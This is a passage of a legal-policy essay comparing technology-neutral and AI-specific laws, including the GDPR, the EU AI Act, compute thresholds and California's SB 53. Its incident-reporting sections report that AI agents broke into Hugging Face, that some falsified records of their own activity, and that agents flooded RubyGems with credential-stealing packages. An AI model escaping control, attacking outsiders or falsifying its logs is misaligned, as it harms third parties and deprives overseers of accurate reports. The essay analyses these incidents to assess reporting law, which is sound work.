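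Supporters of the AI provisions have a better argument on sensitive data. The law firm Osborne Clarke welcomes the provisions for adding certainty where the current rules are hard to apply, and Article 9 is the clearest example. Even the EDPB supports an exception for sensitive data that ends up in a training set incidentally, if the safeguards last throughout the model's life. Agence Europe reports that a Council draft from May would also have let controllers protect sensitive data against further processing instead of erasing it, if removing it meant re-engineering the model. The exception would not have covered data from users' prompts.

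According to noyb's *KI* (2026), Germany wanted to go further and proposed restricting people's rights to information, correction and erasure against AI companies. noyb also lists Germany among the supporters of the October text, but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Both accounts may be right, because the vote covered the whole package and Germany also objected to the package's rules on cookies.

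None of this is law yet. The Council and the Parliament can't start negotiating until the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* describes a draft parliamentary report that would strengthen privacy protections, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 privacy amendments tabled by members. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that talks had paused after a split in the Parliament's largest group.

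In its response to the proposal, the European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, calls for "a more technology-neutral solution" to the uncertainty about AI. Such a solution would be more consistent with recital 15 than Article 88c, which would give AI developers an assurance that a company using the same data for ordinary statistics would not get.

### Results on the four tests

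The GDPR covers the collection of training data, the prompts that users type and the answers they receive. Whether it also covers the trained model is uncertain. Under the EDPB's approach, that depends on the model and on how well people can extract data from it.

The GDPR is detailed, but how it applies to language models is still hard to predict. Developers can reasonably expect to rely on legitimate interests if they offer safeguards, but the best court authority for this is an interim ruling about one company's use of its own users' data. The Italian case against OpenAI took three years and did not settle whether the company had a lawful basis for training. Article 22 is easier to apply because the Court of Justice explained in *SCHUFA* when a recommendation counts as a decision.

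Some of the GDPR's duties work better on language models than others. A computer produced a false and damaging account of Holmen, which is roughly the harm that lawmakers feared in the 1970s. The law recognises that harm, but its remedies of correction and erasure work badly on a model that has no individual entries. The requirement for a lawful basis has been more useful, because it gave regulators a reason to make Meta offer its users a way to object.

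The case for amending the GDPR is weak on legitimate interests, because the text already allows what Article 88c would confirm. It is much stronger on sensitive data, because the Court of Justice's reading of Article 9 would prohibit the usual way of training language models. The UK, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. That reform covers all automated decisions and does not single out AI.

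## Statutes written specifically for AI

Data protection law is hard to apply to language models partly because its drafters had databases in mind. Legislators who write a law for AI can avoid that mismatch by specifying which systems it covers and designing duties to suit them. The European Union and several American states have tried this since 2021. But they could only describe the AI that existed at the time, and they soon had to amend or replace some of these laws.

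### The AI Act before ChatGPT

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI as software built with techniques listed in an annex. The list covered machine learning, methods based on logic and stored knowledge, and statistical methods, including search and optimisation. The Commission could add techniques later.

A second list set out high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, grading students and assessing who can repay a loan. Kaminski and Selbst (2025) describe the core of the Act as a product safety regime, and the procedure resembles the one for toys. A toymaker decides what a toy is for, tests it for that use and keeps the paperwork. Similarly, an AI provider had to identify its system's intended purpose and, if that purpose was on the list, test and document the system before selling it.

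The list of techniques covered too much, because statistical methods include calculations that people once did by hand. The list of uses had a worse problem, because the developer of a general-purpose model does not intend any particular use. The same model can screen job applicants, write a bedtime story or explain a chemical reaction. The developer could therefore argue that its model was not high-risk, which would leave the duties to an employer who used it for screening but knew nothing about how the developer had trained it.

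The member states had noticed this gap before most of the public had used such a model. Their joint position of 6 December 2022 included a few provisions on general-purpose systems but left the details for later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, and its success made settling them urgent. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

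The chapter covers any model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. A provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate and secure the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The legislators also replaced the list of techniques with a test of whether a system infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Article 3(1) adds that the system must have some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. Ludvigsen considers this definition future-proof, and so far he is right, since it covers AI agents without any change. The definition is less clear for simple software. The Act's recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people, but an expert system that reasons from such rules can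 qualify. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some uses of regression, a standard statistical method. Lenders have long scored borrowers with regression, so they still have to work out whether the definition covers their systems.

### A threshold of 10^25 operations

Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) meets this test. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can try to show that its model does not pose such a risk.

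When the negotiators chose this figure, the Commission thought only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini exceeded it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it.

The threshold can also miss capable models. Engineers estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. The table applies this formula to two models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the calculation includes only those 37 billion. The test scores come from DeepSeek's technical report.

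| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training operations | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Score on MATH-500, a test of mathematics | 73.8% | 90.2% |

Llama was trained with almost four times the threshold amount of compute, and DeepSeek-V3 with about a third of it. The Act therefore presumes that Llama poses systemic risk but not that DeepSeek-V3 does, even though DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama on general knowledge and easily beat it at mathematics. Although test scores do not measure danger, the presumption is supposed to track capability, and it does not do so for these two models.

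The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include test results and the number of users. That would cover DeepSeek-V3, but only after someone had noticed and assessed it, and the threshold was meant to make that work unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues point out that technical proxies such as compute become outdated as developers find ways to reach the same capability with less. They also warn that a compute threshold could cover harmless uses such as climate modelling. That should not happen under the AI Act, because its threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The threshold is over-inclusive in a different way, since the presumption still applies to Llama 3.1 even though that model is now far behind the best ones.

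### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission's Digital Omnibus package of November 2025 included a separate proposal to amend the AI Act, which is now law, unlike the proposed changes to the GDPR. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment is dated 8 July 2026 and was published on 24 July. It took effect three days later, less than a week before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start.

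The amendment postponed those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit. For AI built into products such as toys and medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028.

Cooley explains that the first delay was mainly due to the lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that set out how a company should test its system and what records it should keep. The Act states its duties in general terms, such as achieving an appropriate level of accuracy, and relies on standards to make them concrete. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, work on the standards is continuing.

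As a result, the part of the Act that the Commission designed in 2021 will not apply until more than six years after the proposal. The chapter on general-purpose models, which negotiators added late, has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change it. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce that chapter in August 2026.

Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also banned providers from marketing systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Act's original list of banned practices included neither, although people were already using AI for both.

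This ban avoids the 2021 mistake about intended purpose. A provider breaks it by designing a system to make such images, or by lacking "reasonable and adequate" safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the design. The second part covers a general-purpose image generator whose developer never meant it to undress anyone. It is a technology-specific standard, a type of rule that Wang and colleagues expected to be rare.

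### Colorado's two acts

Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad American law on AI, in May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that were a substantial factor in a consequential decision about someone, such as whether to offer a job, a loan or a home. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems.

Nobody ever had to comply with Colorado's AI Act. Its duties were due to start in February 2026, but legislators delayed them until the end of June 2026 in a special session in August 2025. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that a new law, SB 26-189, repealed and replaced the act on 14 May 2026. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the replacement as narrower.

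The new law applies from 1 January 2027 and covers "automated decision-making technology". According to yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, this is technology that processes personal data and produces output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. Deployers must tell people beforehand that they are using it. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language and tell the person how to ask for human review. People can also have incorrect data corrected.

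PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its results. That is a fair description of the definition, which a language model or an old credit-scoring formula could meet equally well. After two years of work on an AI statute, Colorado's law looks a lot like Article 22 of the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016 without any special provision for AI, though Colorado's notices are more detailed.

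Some of the new wording is no clearer than the old. The law applies only if the technology "materially influences" a decision, and in August the attorney general was still consulting on whether the threshold for material influence should be low or high. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would appear shortly before the law took effect. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw noted that this promise is not binding. The Chamber represents businesses that would welcome any delay, but its complaint about the timetable is reasonable.

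### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks.

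GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices rather than prescribing measures, and requires them to disclose the evidence so that legislators can base later laws on it. On this view, the act was partly intended to be amended.

An early version of the bill was easier to update. It would have let the attorney general redefine which developers counted as large, according to the California Assembly's mid-2025 analysis. The bill's sponsors removed that power in September to reduce opposition, according to a later analysis (California Assembly, 2025). They also dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. The Department of Technology may now only advise the legislature on whom the act should cover.

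*California SB 53* (2025) recognizes that its thresholds might not last. Its opening findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### The incidents that nobody had to report

That time came within a year. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 was in force, and it was meant to tell the state about exactly this kind of loss of control. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* sets out the four kinds of critical safety incident in the act:

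- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's parameters without authorisation, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

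The agents injured nobody, and no one has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. It might have applied because some agents falsified the records of their own activity, but OpenAI would first have had to conclude that the falsification materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. LawAI argues that no developer can make that judgment with confidence, and a developer that would rather not report can easily decide that the increase wasn't material.

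The reporting duty may also not have applied because of the compute threshold. It covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, however serious their conduct, and public information does not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in is one of them.

New York and Illinois chose much the same definition. The Illinois law follows California's and New York's (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The governor of Illinois signed it ten days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and New York's law takes effect only in January 2027, so California's was the relevant law at the time. An MIT Technology Review investigation, summarised in Newsroom America's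 *Media Monitor* (2026), found that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incidents and that all three laws fail to address dangerous precursors to a catastrophe.

New York nearly adopted a better definition. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. That wording describes the intrusion quite well. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

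The AI Act did produce a report, since OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. But the text of the Act did not clearly require one. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
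- serious harm to property or the environment

The drafters wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added the chapter on models. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and LawAI thinks "property" probably means physical objects.

The Commission filled the gap with guidelines that treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, does the same. The guidelines mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of a secure environment, so they seem to cover a breach carried out by a model as well as a breach of the model itself.

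It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The main model in the break-in was internal, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, during the incident. OpenAI's duty to report may therefore have depended on when it released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

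### Duties that assume a single task

Legislators can also define AI broadly enough to cover general-purpose models, then impose duties that only make sense for other kinds of AI. Wang and colleagues cite New Mexico's HB 60, a 2025 bill that did not pass. It described AI as technology that generates "content, decisions, predictions, or recommendations", which plainly includes a chatbot. But it also required disclosure of the "sources or owners of the datasets" and of the "factors in the data" behind an output.

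A letting agency could comply if it used a program trained to predict which tenants will pay their rent. Suppose the developer trained it on income, previous arrears and length of employment from 200,000 past tenancies with three landlords. The agency could name the landlords and list the three factors, and a rejected applicant could check whether the agency had her income right.

If the agency instead pastes applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to rank them, the agency cannot meet either duty in a useful way. The training data came from billions of pages with millions of owners, almost none of them connected with renting. The model has no list of factors, and any list it wrote on request might be inaccurate. The agency would have to break the law, stop using the model or make a meaningless disclosure. A rejected applicant needs an explanation just as much whichever tool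 the agency uses, so the purpose of the duty still applies even though its wording does not.

Wang and colleagues find the reverse problem in the bill that became New York's frontier law. The bill defined AI broadly enough to include a model that predicts rents, but its provisions on the theft of model parameters make sense only for large generative models. This mismatch is less harmful because the developer of a rent predictor can ignore duties that never arise.

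### Updating the rules without a new statute

Defenders of AI-specific statutes can reply that such laws need not go out of date, because legislators can leave the details to instruments that are quicker to change. The AI Act has several such instruments, with mixed results.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a measure that becomes law unless the Parliament or the Council objects. This power is of limited use because no compute threshold can cover DeepSeek-V3 and exclude the weaker Llama 3.1, which used more compute. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would release Llama 3.1 but still leave out DeepSeek-V3, while lowering it to 3 × 10^24 would cover DeepSeek-V3 along with many weaker models that used as much compute. The power to add other indicators, such as benchmarks, is more promising, but the Commission would then have to keep those current too.

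The code of practice has achieved more. It appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, though Meta refused. Its definition of a reportable incident fits the break-in at Hugging Face much better than the Act's definition does, and the code took only months to write. But neither the code nor the guidelines can bind a court, and a company that reads the Act literally can decline to report, as OpenAI may have done over RubyGems.

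Standards have been the least successful so far. They were supposed to make the Act's general duties precise, but they were late. Because the legislature had delegated these details, the duties were delayed too.

California is now reconsidering the flexibility it gave up. In a September 2026 executive order, the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on incident reporting, audits and shutdown powers (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The resulting proposals include wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). As of 1 December, four legislators had drafted bills, but none had passed (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

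LawAI's proposals would correct most of the faults that the break-in exposed. Developers would have to report events that anyone can observe, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not harm follows. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Office of Emergency Services could add categories of reportable events by regulation, restoring some of the flexibility that the legislature removed from SB 53 in 2025.

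### Results on the four tests

The AI Act's general definition easily covers language models and agents. The gaps in coverage appear where drafters had to specify a number or a type of event. Those specifics determined whether anyone had to report the most serious AI incident of 2026, and California law probably did not require a report.

Compute thresholds are more predictable than almost anything in the older statutes, because a developer can calculate its training compute before training starts. The dates when AI statutes take effect have been much less predictable. A company that prepared for Colorado's first act spent money on duties that never applied, and the amendment that delayed the EU's high-risk rules until December 2027 came into force six days before those rules were due to apply.

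These laws fit their purposes best where they require something the hacking statutes do not, such as reporting an escape. The AI Act at least gave OpenAI a regulator to notify and a reason to notify it. The laws fit worst where they use a proxy for what concerned legislators, such as the amount of computation instead of dangerous capabilities, or casualties instead of early warnings.

Statutes written specifically for AI have needed amendment far more than the older laws. Legislators rewrote the AI Act before adopting it and amended it within two years of its coming into force. Colorado replaced its act before it applied to anyone, and California's governor proposed to strengthen SB 53 in its first year. New laws often need early corrections, and the AI Act's postponement had more to do with late standards than with changes in AI. But the chapter on general-purpose models and the proposals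 on incident reporting both responded to AI that the original drafters had not anticipated. The drafters of the 1986 hacking law had the same problem, but it took much longer to appear.

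## The arguments for neutral and for specific drafting

Supporters of technology-neutral drafting could argue that the first AI statutes prove them right, because those statutes had problems and did not last long. Opponents can reply that a law that goes out of date at least makes legislators look at the problem again. Lawyers were having this argument about wiretaps, copyright and genetically modified crops long before ChatGPT, and much of it applies to AI.

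### Durability

The most common argument for neutrality is that technology changes faster than legislatures do. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 made it much harder for the government to intercept foreigners' calls sent by cable than those sent by satellite. By the 2000s most international calls travelled over fibre-optic cable. Mike McConnell, then director of national intelligence, complained that the law was "a snapshot of outdated technology", and in 2008 Congress removed the distinction for foreigners abroad.

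Paul Ohm, who testified to the Senate in 2026 about the Hugging Face break-in, tells this story in the Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010), then questions whether it is accurate. Other experts had told Congress that cables already carried a large share of overseas calls in 1978. If they were right, Congress may have had good reasons for the distinction. Ohm could not determine which account was right, but he suspects that legislators saw less need to find out because they put too much faith in neutrality.

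He also shows that neutral wording can outlast the evidence behind it. In 1994 Congress required telecommunications carriers to make their systems easy to wiretap. The hearings were almost entirely about digital telephone switches, but the text was neutral, and in 2005 regulators extended it to broadband and internet calls. The GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data reached AI training in a similar way. In both cases the wording covered the new technology, but legislators had never considered whether it should.

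A technology-neutral statute can also be written around a particular way of doing business. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that parts of the AI Act risk locking in one arrangement of developers, suppliers and customers, when real arrangements are already more complex than the Act's drafters anticipated.

### Equal treatment

Others value neutrality as equal treatment. ITIF, a Washington think tank, objected in *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* (2023) that the EU's proposed Act would cover many systems that needed no new rules, when the special concern was machine learning that people cannot interpret. The objection is compatible with Ludvigsen's view that the final Act's definition is neutral only in that it does not depend on the type of AI. ITIF's position is a little awkward, because a law limited to uninterpretable machine learning would have to single out a technique.

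Ohm thinks the word "neutrality" adds nothing here. Legislators should treat similar technologies alike and different ones differently, which requires comparing them. His example is border guards searching laptops. Civil liberties groups had argued that a laptop holds so much personal material that it is more like a home. The law professor Nathan Sales disagreed, arguing that the principle of neutrality required the same rule for a laptop as for a pad of paper. In Ohm's view, the comparison settles the matter whoever is right, and adding a "principle" to one side counts the same consideration twice.

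People also invoke technology neutrality when it suits them. Duke University Libraries describes how publishers suing Georgia State University relied on it to compare electronic course readings with printed ones. But in a later case about Aereo, a service that streamed broadcast television, a former head of the US Copyright Office argued on the rights holders' side that new technologies should be presumed illegal until legislators had examined them.

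### Evasion by switching technique

A company can escape a technology-specific law by using a different technology to achieve the same result. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU rules on genetically modified crops, which target recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis, in which chemicals or radiation cause random mutations, and produced crops with similar commercial traits and possibly similar or greater risks. The example is weakened by the fact that plant breeders had already used mutagenesis for decades and the EU deliberately exempted it because of its long safety record.

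The risk remains for AI, since a developer could keep a model's training just below 10^25 operations to avoid the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk. But neutral wording does not prevent this kind of behaviour. The word "accesses" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act names no technique, yet since the Perplexity ruling a developer can reduce its legal risk by running an agent's browser on the customer's laptop instead of in a data centre.

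### The case for leaving the law alone

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, goes further in *Law Proofing the Future* and argues against most new legislation on technology. He describes how new technologies, from the printing press to video games, have repeatedly prompted wonder, then fear, then lawmaking. He thinks the resulting laws tend to be bad because the largest companies shape them, legislators cannot know enough to get the details right, and agencies find rules so hard to revise that they let them become outdated. When Mississippi required social networks to check users' ages, for example, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there. Dickinson would rely on contract, tort and criminal law, which judges can develop case by case.

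*The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) disputes the common belief that stricter digital regulation inevitably holds back innovation. Even if Bradford is right, Dickinson's point about what legislators can know still stands. His history is easier to criticise, because it lists panics that now look foolish but leaves out early laws that worked.

His faith in judges has some support from Ohm, who notes that a judge's mistake directly affects only the parties to one case, and that later litigants can expose it. A legislature's mistake applies to everyone and is hard to repeal. But judges can correct a mistake only if later cases reach them, and settlements such as those by Anthropic and Character Technologies keep rulings away from appeals courts.

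Two other American think tanks make a simpler case. The Cato Institute argues that laws against particular harms already cover much of what worries people about AI. It cites a 2024 notice in which FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, pointed its members to existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. It also cites the sanctions judges have imposed on lawyers who filed briefs with invented citations. AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) argues that the law should punish bad outcomes "no matter the means", just as killing someone is illegal whether the killer uses a hammer, a car or AI. It also mocks the definition of AI in Colorado's first act, challenging readers to exclude a light switch from it. That is an exaggeration, since a switch does not infer anything in the ordinary sense, but Colorado has since replaced the act with one that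 defines its scope differently.

The hammer comparison works when a person is using the tool, but it fails for the Hugging Face break-in, because the main federal hacking offence requires intentional access and no human seems to have intended it. Wang and colleagues also point out that punishment after the event may be inadequate if the harm is catastrophic or irreversible. Nor does a law against causing harm require anyone to report a near miss.

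Cato concedes that general laws can burden AI in unintended ways. It proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator suspends some rules for selected companies, usually for a limited time, and observes the effects. A sandbox would help a company facing an outdated licensing rule more than it would help someone whom the existing rules fail to protect.

### Laws that expire when the technology changes

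Ohm's argument for specific drafting concerns government surveillance. A 1986 federal statute regulated pen registers, devices that record which numbers someone calls, in terms of "numbers dialed". That wording applied easily to mobile phones as well as landlines, but it did not clearly cover the internet. The Justice Department therefore had to ask Congress for wider powers. Congress refused several times, then agreed in 2001, replacing the old phrase with "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information".

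Ohm calls this a technology sunset. An ordinary sunset clause ends a statute on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so they have to guess the right date. If the 1986 statute had expired after four years, Congress would have had nothing new to discuss, and even after ten years the internet would still have been too young. The share of American households with internet access rose from 18% in 1997 to 41.5% in 2000, so the old wording stopped working at about the right time.

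The example also shows a weakness in the argument. Congress made the change in the USA PATRIOT Act, which it passed within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ohm says Congress had already had time to deliberate, but the weeks after the attacks were a poor time for a careful second look. Because the new wording was neutral, Congress may never have to reconsider it.

Ohm accepts that his approach needs neutral law in the background. When a surveillance statute lapses, the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches still apply, and their vagueness makes government lawyers cautious. Telephone companies that fear lawsuits are cautious too. He also warns against being too specific. In 2002 Congress required reports on an FBI internet surveillance tool and identified it by its model number, DCS-1000. He would have used a slightly more general term, "packet-capture device".

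The argument is harder to apply to AI companies. The Constitution still restrains the government if a surveillance law lapses, but if an AI law lapses, companies are bound only by other laws, which don't impose some of the same duties. For example, California's reporting duty covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with fewer operations, the duty would not cover those models, and the hacking statutes would not replace it. Legislators might also fail to act when needed. Members of Congress have been proposing to amend Section 230 for generative AI since 2023, but no amendment has passed.

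### Who decides what neutral wording means

The US Copyright Act of 1976 defines copies to include works fixed "by any method now known or later developed", which is about as neutral as a statute can be. Greenberg criticises this approach in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016). Linford's *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing* summarises Greenberg's thesis as the claim that neutrality has worthwhile goals but gets in the way of achieving them. Linford agrees with much of this but blames some of the problems on judges who did not follow the neutral approach. That is a fair reply to Greenberg, but it is less reassuring for drafters because they cannot choose which judges will apply their statutes.

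Chris Reed, who complained in 2007 about the many meanings of neutrality, also pointed out that very general wording moves law-making from legislatures to courts. In the fair use cases, for example, two judges in San Francisco disagreed about whether a flood of competing books counts as market harm. Congress meant judges to develop fair use, so this is not necessarily a fault, but elected legislators have not decided one of the largest economic questions about AI.

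Almada (2024), in *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence*, argues that technology-neutral regulation is delegation, because legislators leave someone else to decide whether and how the technical details matter. He would therefore focus less on whether a text mentions technology and more on who receives the power to decide and what constrains them.

The most useful idea in the debate is that open-ended statutes delegate decisions, because the recipients differ so much. Fair use leaves decisions to judges, who publish reasons and face appeals. The AI Act leaves much of the detail to standards bodies, which delivered late. California's SB 53 lets developers judge whether a model's deception is serious enough to report. Ohm objected to neutral surveillance laws on similar grounds, because they let the agencies that want information decide how much they may collect.

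A difficulty with Almada's account is that specific laws also delegate. The AI Act's compute threshold is highly specific, yet the Commission can change it. If every kind of statute delegates something, neutrality must involve more than delegation.

### Combining the two

Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, treat neutral and specific rules as options for a legislator to choose between, while most of the recent writers on AI would use both. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* suggests broad statutes with more specific guidance from regulators. Data protection law partly works this way, and has no special rules for security cameras or workplace monitoring, for instance, but the paper warns against treating it as a model.

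Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models make neutral rules harder to apply. Because these models have no fixed use, regulators who want to control the model itself fall back on what they can measure, such as computing power. The resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

They still recommend neutral rules aimed at uses and consequences as the default. They would allow rules based on technical features only under these conditions:

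- Neutral regulation is demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of a specific rule outweigh its harms.

One of their candidates is a requirement that image generators have filters against nonconsensual sexual images of real people. The harm is well documented, and people can make these images too quickly and cheaply for laws that apply afterwards to catch most cases. The EU's new ban on marketing image generators without reasonable safeguards comes close to this requirement.

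The conditions are harder to apply to catastrophic risks. Wang and colleagues want evidence of the harm but accept that such risks have little or no historical data, which is partly why they would allow specific rules in advance. Legislators who insist on evidence may act too late, but they could justify almost any rule if plausible scenarios were enough. For at least one of these risks, the break-in at Hugging Face provided evidence without a catastrophe, by showing that agents can escape and attack outsiders.

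Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose changing the mix of principles and rules over time. Regulators would start with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and closely supervise how developers meet them. More of the requirements would become detailed rules as people learned what works. The proposal is mainly about the choice between rules and standards, not between neutral and specific drafting, since even the broad duty applies only to frontier AI. It suits a field in which developers know more than regulators about safety methods.

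The paper states the assumptions behind its advice, including that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The proposal therefore depends on regulators who can tell good practice from bad, and the paper calls for building that capacity urgently. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems after the detailed second layer ran late.

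### Which state laws are "generally applicable"

In the United States, the choice between neutral and specific drafting could decide which state laws survive. In 2025 Congress considered withholding federal money for ten years from states that regulated AI models. The Senate dropped the plan, but many later proposals would override state AI laws while sparing "generally applicable" laws.

Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, finds little agreement among experts on what “generally applicable” means. The term clearly excludes SB 53, which imposes duties specifically on AI companies. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is harder to classify. It protects musicians against unauthorised copying of their voices by any technological means, but legislators obviously passed it because AI had become good at imitating singers. Bullock also raises the case of laws that were not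 written for AI but burden it more than other technologies.

A court could look only at what a law's text covers, or it could ask about the law's main aim. The proposals Cato describes take the second approach and would override a law only if its "primary purpose" was to regulate AI. The table gives the likely result of each test for some state laws.

| State law | What its text covers | Test based on the text | Test based on primary purpose |
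|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI models | Overridden | Overridden |
| California's section 1714.46 | The defence that AI acted autonomously | Overridden | Unclear |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Automated decision-making technology | Unclear | Probably overridden |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Copying a voice by any technological means | Survives | Unclear |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful or unfair business practices | Survives | Survives |

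Section 1714.46 shows why the purpose test is hard to apply, because it names AI only to stop defendants from using AI to escape older laws. Cato suggests clarifying that a state may update a general law to include violations committed with AI, and this change might save section 1714.46.

A test based on the text would be easier to apply but would give states an incentive to leave out the word "AI". A legislature that wanted reports of escaped agents might have to require them for all automated systems, which would burden companies whose software has never escaped. It would choose neutral wording to survive a lawsuit, whether or not that wording suited the problem. Bullock found no cases that do much to clarify the phrase in this context, and he expects extensive litigation in which courts may well disagree.

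### What the evidence can show

Almost all the evidence in this debate comes from case studies, court records and public consultations. A case study can show how a particular statute failed, as Ohm's do, but its author chooses the case. Consultations, such as the UK's on copyright and AI, record only the views of people who chose to respond.

Nobody has run anything like a controlled comparison, in which similar jurisdictions face the same problem and differ only in how they draft the law. The American, British and European copyright exceptions are perhaps the closest, but those legal systems also differ in their courts, remedies and the number of AI companies they deal with, so it is hard to know how much of the difference in results comes from the drafting.

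Court records make statutes look less clear than they are, because people rarely litigate when the answer is obvious. If a statute gives a clear answer in 990 disputes out of 1,000, and the other ten go to court, a reader of law reports sees only the ten and concludes that the statute is unclear. A lack of cases is just as hard to interpret. American courts have heard few disputes over purchases by AI agents, possibly because the contracting statutes work. British courts have heard few about computer-generated works, more likely because hardly anyone relies on the clause.

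Age also distorts the comparison. Courts have had decades to settle the meaning of the older laws still in use, and people tend to forget the ones that failed. The AI statutes are still at the stage when new laws need correcting. Counting amendments therefore makes specific drafting look worse than it may be.

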